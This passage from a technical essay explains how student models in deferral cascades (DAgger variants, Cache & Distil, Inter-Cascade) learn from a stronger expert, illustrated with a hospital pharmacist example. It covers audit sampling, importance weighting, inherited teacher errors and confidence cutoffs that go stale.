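Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best available student over all the situations collected. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the extra cost is at most 4 for plain imitation and at most 0.2 plus a constant for DAgger with $u = 1$.

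The advantage disappears if the expert can't undo a mistake, because $u$ can then be as large as $T$. The error rate $\epsilon_N$ may also be larger than $\epsilon$, because a small student may copy the expert well in ordinary situations but lack the capacity to learn all the recoveries too.

The argument doesn't apply to separate questions from different nurses, because those questions don't depend on the student's earlier answers. It does apply inside an amplified system, where if a student wrongly reports that a patient's kidneys are normal, the next subquestion may be what the usual dose is. It also applies to a student that writes its answer token by token, which is a reason to let the student generate the text during distillation while the teacher scores it.

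### Students that choose when to ask

In DAgger, the expert labels every input the student encounters. For the hospital's 1,000 weekly questions, that would take the pharmacist 333 hours. Later versions let the student select which inputs the expert labels.

Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced SafeDAgger in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* and tested it in a car-racing simulator. One neural network steered the car using camera images. A second network, the safety policy, predicted whether its steering would differ from an expert program's by more than a set amount. If so, the expert program took over, and only those moments became new training examples. After each round, Zhang and Cho retrained both networks.

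The first driver, which had only copied the expert, completed its laps perfectly when the safety policy could hand control to the expert. The policy did this 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic, and less often in later rounds. After three rounds, the driver needed no help. DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of new examples, chosen at random from those it collected. This suggests that the moments SafeDAgger flagged were more informative, although SafeDAgger also let the expert take over during data collection, unlike DAgger.

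*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has a robot ask a person for help when several copies of its policy disagree, which suggests the situation is new, or when it predicts that it will probably fail. The second test covers familiar but delicate moments, such as lowering a ring over a peg. After training on that task, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 24 for SafeDAgger and 57 when a person watched constantly during training and chose when to step in. With either test removed, it succeeded in 49.

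Part of this advantage may come from the person teaching the robot more. In successful training runs, the person performed about 44 actions per run with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with SafeDAgger. The robot also asked for help more often than its 1% target suggests, because each of its two cutoffs flagged roughly 1% of moments, for a total of 1.9%. A hospital with two reasons for deferring would have to divide the pharmacist's time between them.

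### Cascades that retrain

In *Cache & Distil*, Ramírez, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) applied the loop to language models. A small T5 model classified requests, and a larger OpenAI model answered those it passed on. Every 1,000 requests, the team retrained the small model from scratch on all the larger model's answers so far. The most reliable rule was to pass on the requests with the narrowest margin between the small model's two most likely labels, which beat choosing at random on all four tasks.

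Choosing carefully which requests to defer helped even more when the team never retrained the small model. The combined system was then right 74.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.3% for random choices. If the deferred requests had been much better training examples than random ones, retraining should have widened the gap. Much of the benefit seems to come from the stronger system answering those requests correctly, although retraining also leaves fewer errors to correct, which could itself narrow the gap.

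Nie, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams*, continuously updated the small models in a cascade that ran from a simple word-based classifier through BERT to GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 answered everything at first, and the smaller models took over more inputs as they learned from its answers. On film reviews, the cascade was 92.5% accurate with GPT-3.5 answering about 30% of them, compared with 94.2% for GPT-3.5 alone. BERT scored 90.2% after training on the same number of GPT-3.5 answers, but it couldn't defer any test reviews, so the comparison doesn't show that learning from deferred reviews works better. The share of GPT-3.5 calls avoided ranged from about 90% on hate speech to about 20% on fact-checking.

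### Inter-Cascade

Retraining takes time, and a company that rents a model through an interface may be unable to do it. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Inter-Cascade, a system first released in September 2025 that stores lessons as text instead of retraining the weak model. When the strong model answers a deferred question, it also writes a strategy, which is general advice for solving problems of that kind. For each new question, the system finds the two most similar stored questions and adds their answers and strategies to the weak model's prompt. The weak model then answers or defers based on its token probabilities. In the hospital, the pharmacist would leave a note on how to adjust doses of a certain antibiotic, and the student would read it the next time the drug came up.

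Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the weak model and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the strong one, and compared Inter-Cascade with an ordinary cascade of the same models:

| Questions | Strong model alone | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Inter-Cascade | Deferred, ordinary | Deferred, Inter-Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 69.4% | 66.0% | 70.4% | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| GSM-Plus | 73.6% | 52.8% | 58.3% | 46.3% | 32.4% |
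| MetaMath | 79.7% | 65.2% | 71.6% | 49.3% | 23.7% |
| NASA history | 78.8% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 26.7% | 22.5% |

On the first two sets, the cascade accuracies leave out questions that neither model answered with enough confidence.

The largest gains were in mathematics, where the sets contain many variations on the same problems, so a stored strategy often fits the next question closely. The NASA questions have no such variations, and the weak model's own accuracy on them rose only from 66.2% to 66.7%. A hospital that often gets the same kinds of question might see a gain between these two.

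The advice mattered more than the stored answers. When Wu and colleagues stored only questions and answers, the weak model deferred 65% of GSM-Symbolic questions, more than in the ordinary cascade. (*Continuous Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026) takes the simpler route of reusing stored answers directly for similar questions, with no student at all.)

The weak model deferred less often in Inter-Cascade, but it was still not safe to rely on. The reported rates imply that, on MetaMath, 44% of the answers it gave without deferring were wrong in the ordinary cascade, compared with 29% in Inter-Cascade. Because it answered so many more questions itself in Inter-Cascade, it still gave a wrong answer to about 22% of all questions in both systems.

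### Errors that never enter the data

All these loops train the student mainly on questions it answered with low confidence. When the hospital's student defers its 100 least confident answers, 60 errors become training pairs, but the 48 errors it made with 0.95 confidence do not. A student that gives the right answer a probability of 0.03 would learn more from that example than from any deferred one, but it is never trained on the correction. The next student can repeat the error with the same confidence, whatever caused it.

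A deferral rule trained on the same data has the same blind spot. Nie and colleagues trained their rule to predict where a small model would disagree with GPT-3.5, using only inputs that GPT-3.5 had answered. At first GPT-3.5 answered every input, but later it answered mostly those the rule had flagged. Their system also sent some inputs straight to GPT-3.5 at random, which can expose confident errors, but the probability of doing so shrank over time. These checks therefore became rarer as the small models answered more of the inputs.

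Deferred questions are also unrepresentative of ordinary ones. Suppose nurses ask 1,000 questions about one antibiotic. The student answers 900 routine ones, for which the full dose is right, and defers 100, of which 80 need half the dose. Half the dose is right for 8% of all the questions but for 80% of the stored pairs. A new student trained only on those pairs could start halving doses for patients who need the full amount. Training on the older data as well, as DAgger does, reduces this danger.

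### What an audit sample adds

An audit of randomly chosen questions, as in Christiano's counterfactual loop, can find confident errors. Suppose a group of hospitals receives a million questions, and the student makes confident errors on 0.5% of them, or 5,000. Auditing 0.1% means checking 1,000 questions, which takes 333 hours and finds about

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.005 = 5$$

of the errors. The other 4,995 go uncorrected. Finding 100 would take 20,000 audits, or almost 6,700 hours.

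How useful the five errors found by the audit are depends on how many causes the errors have. If all 5,000 come from one shortcut, such as ignoring kidney results, five examples should be enough for someone to notice the pattern and write training questions about it. If they come from 50 causes with 100 errors each, the audit has only about a 10% chance of finding a given cause, so it would find about five of the 50.

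Five errors also give only a rough estimate of the total, since the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.16% to 1.2%.

The audit can check some kinds of questions more often than others. The hospitals could audit 5% of questions about dangerous drugs and 0.05% of the rest, as long as they record each audited question's probability of selection.

### Importance weighting

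Those probabilities make it possible to correct the distortion in the training data. If the hospital sends question $i$ to the pharmacist with probability $\pi_i$, it gives the resulting pair a weight of $1/\pi_i$. The estimated average loss over all $N$ questions is

$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{sent}} \frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Question $i$ contributes $\ell_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and zero otherwise, so on average it contributes $\ell_i$, the same as if the pharmacist had answered every question.

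In the antibiotic example, the 100 deferred questions each have $\pi_i = 1$ and a weight of 1. If the hospital audits 1% of the 900 kept questions, it gets nine more pairs, each with a weight of 100. The weighted total is $100 + 900 = 1{,}000$. Half the dose is right for 80 of these, or 8%, which matches the true rate.

This works only if every question has some chance of reaching the pharmacist. Under a strict confidence cutoff, $\pi_i$ is zero for the questions the student keeps, so the data contains none of them to reweight. An audit rate of 0.1% makes $\pi_i$ positive, but each audited pair then counts a thousand times as much as a deferred one, so the new student may depend heavily on which few errors the audit happened to find. Capping the weights makes training steadier but brings back some of the bias.

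The weights given to training questions affect what a distilled student learns, because it has to divide limited capacity among the questions. A student large enough to learn the right answer to every question would eventually need no such weights, because the right answers don't depend on how often each question appears. Full weighting prepares a distilled student to answer every question, though it will still defer some. A hospital could reasonably give less weight to questions it expects the next student to defer.

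### Questions the student cannot learn

Some deferred questions stay too hard for a student of the same size, however many answers it trains on. On the fact-checking task in Nie and colleagues' study, where guessing would get about 50% right, the simple classifier got 56.5% after training on 700 GPT-3.5 answers and 57.1% after 2,800. BERT rose from 61.7% to 70.8% with the same data.

A student that can't work out the reasoning behind such questions may memorise the stored answers instead. It then becomes confident about questions that only look similar, and stops deferring them. To detect this, the hospital can leave some deferred pairs out of training and test the new student on them. If it does no better than the old one, the hospital should drop that kind of question from the training data and keep deferring it.

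### Copying the stronger system's mistakes

Both retraining cascades treat the larger model's answers as correct. GPT-3.5 was wrong about 20% of the time on fact-checking, and it may be wrong more often on deferred questions, which tend to be harder.

Ramírez and colleagues found that their student seemed robust to errors in the larger model's answers. That is plausible when the errors are scattered, because correct answers to similar questions outweigh them. If the stronger system makes the same mistake every time, the data contain no correct answers to outweigh it. They also found that the larger model's margin between its top two answers was clearly smaller when it was wrong, so a hospital could give less weight to answers the stronger system was unsure about.

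Training the student on a consistent mistake also makes the mistake harder to correct. Suppose the pharmacist doesn't know about a newly discovered drug interaction. As long as the student defers questions about that combination, the pharmacist can answer them correctly as soon as they learn of the interaction. If the student has already trained on the old answers, it repeats them without deferring, and the pharmacist no longer sees the questions.

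The hospital should therefore record the date and source of every stored pair. If it stores written strategies, as Inter-Cascade does, it can remove a faulty one immediately by deleting it, whereas a trained student needs retraining. But the strategies can be wrong from the start. On two of the four sets in the table, Wu and colleagues accepted every strategy the strong model wrote, although that model was wrong on more than a fifth of the questions. The cascade's accuracy still improved on both sets.

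### Cutoffs that go stale

Retraining can leave the old cutoff too low. Suppose a student gives 600 of its 1,000 weekly answers a confidence of 0.95, and 48 of those are wrong. After training on a year of deferred questions, it gives 800 answers that confidence, and 96 are wrong. If the cutoff stays at 0.90, twice as many wrong answers reach the nurses, even though the drop in the deferral rate from 40% to 20% looks like progress.

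Inter-Cascade keeps its cutoff fixed while its store of strategies grows. Wu and colleagues prove that this growth improves the weak model's guarantee, assuming the model keeps more questions and makes fewer total errors on them. Their NASA results don't fit that assumption, since the reported rates imply that wrong answers above the cutoff rose from 18.0% to 19.1% of all questions.

Some of the other systems update their cutoffs automatically. ThriftyDAgger and *Cache & Distil* set theirs from the ranking of past scores, so that the student defers a chosen share of inputs. This limits the expert's workload but doesn't control the error rate, because a student that has become confident in wrong answers still defers the planned number of inputs, but not the ones it gets wrong. SafeDAgger goes further by retraining its safety policy to predict the new driving policy's errors.

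The hospital can use its audits to choose a new cutoff before the new student answers any nurse. It runs the student on old audited questions and compares its answers with the pharmacist's. The student could have memorised the answers to questions it trained on, so the hospital has to set some audited questions aside for testing. It also has to set aside some deferred questions, because the new student will answer some that the old one deferred. The hospital should weight the two groups as it did in training. The pharmacist doesn't have to answer anything again, and the hospital can reuse the test questions for later students until the nurses' questions change.
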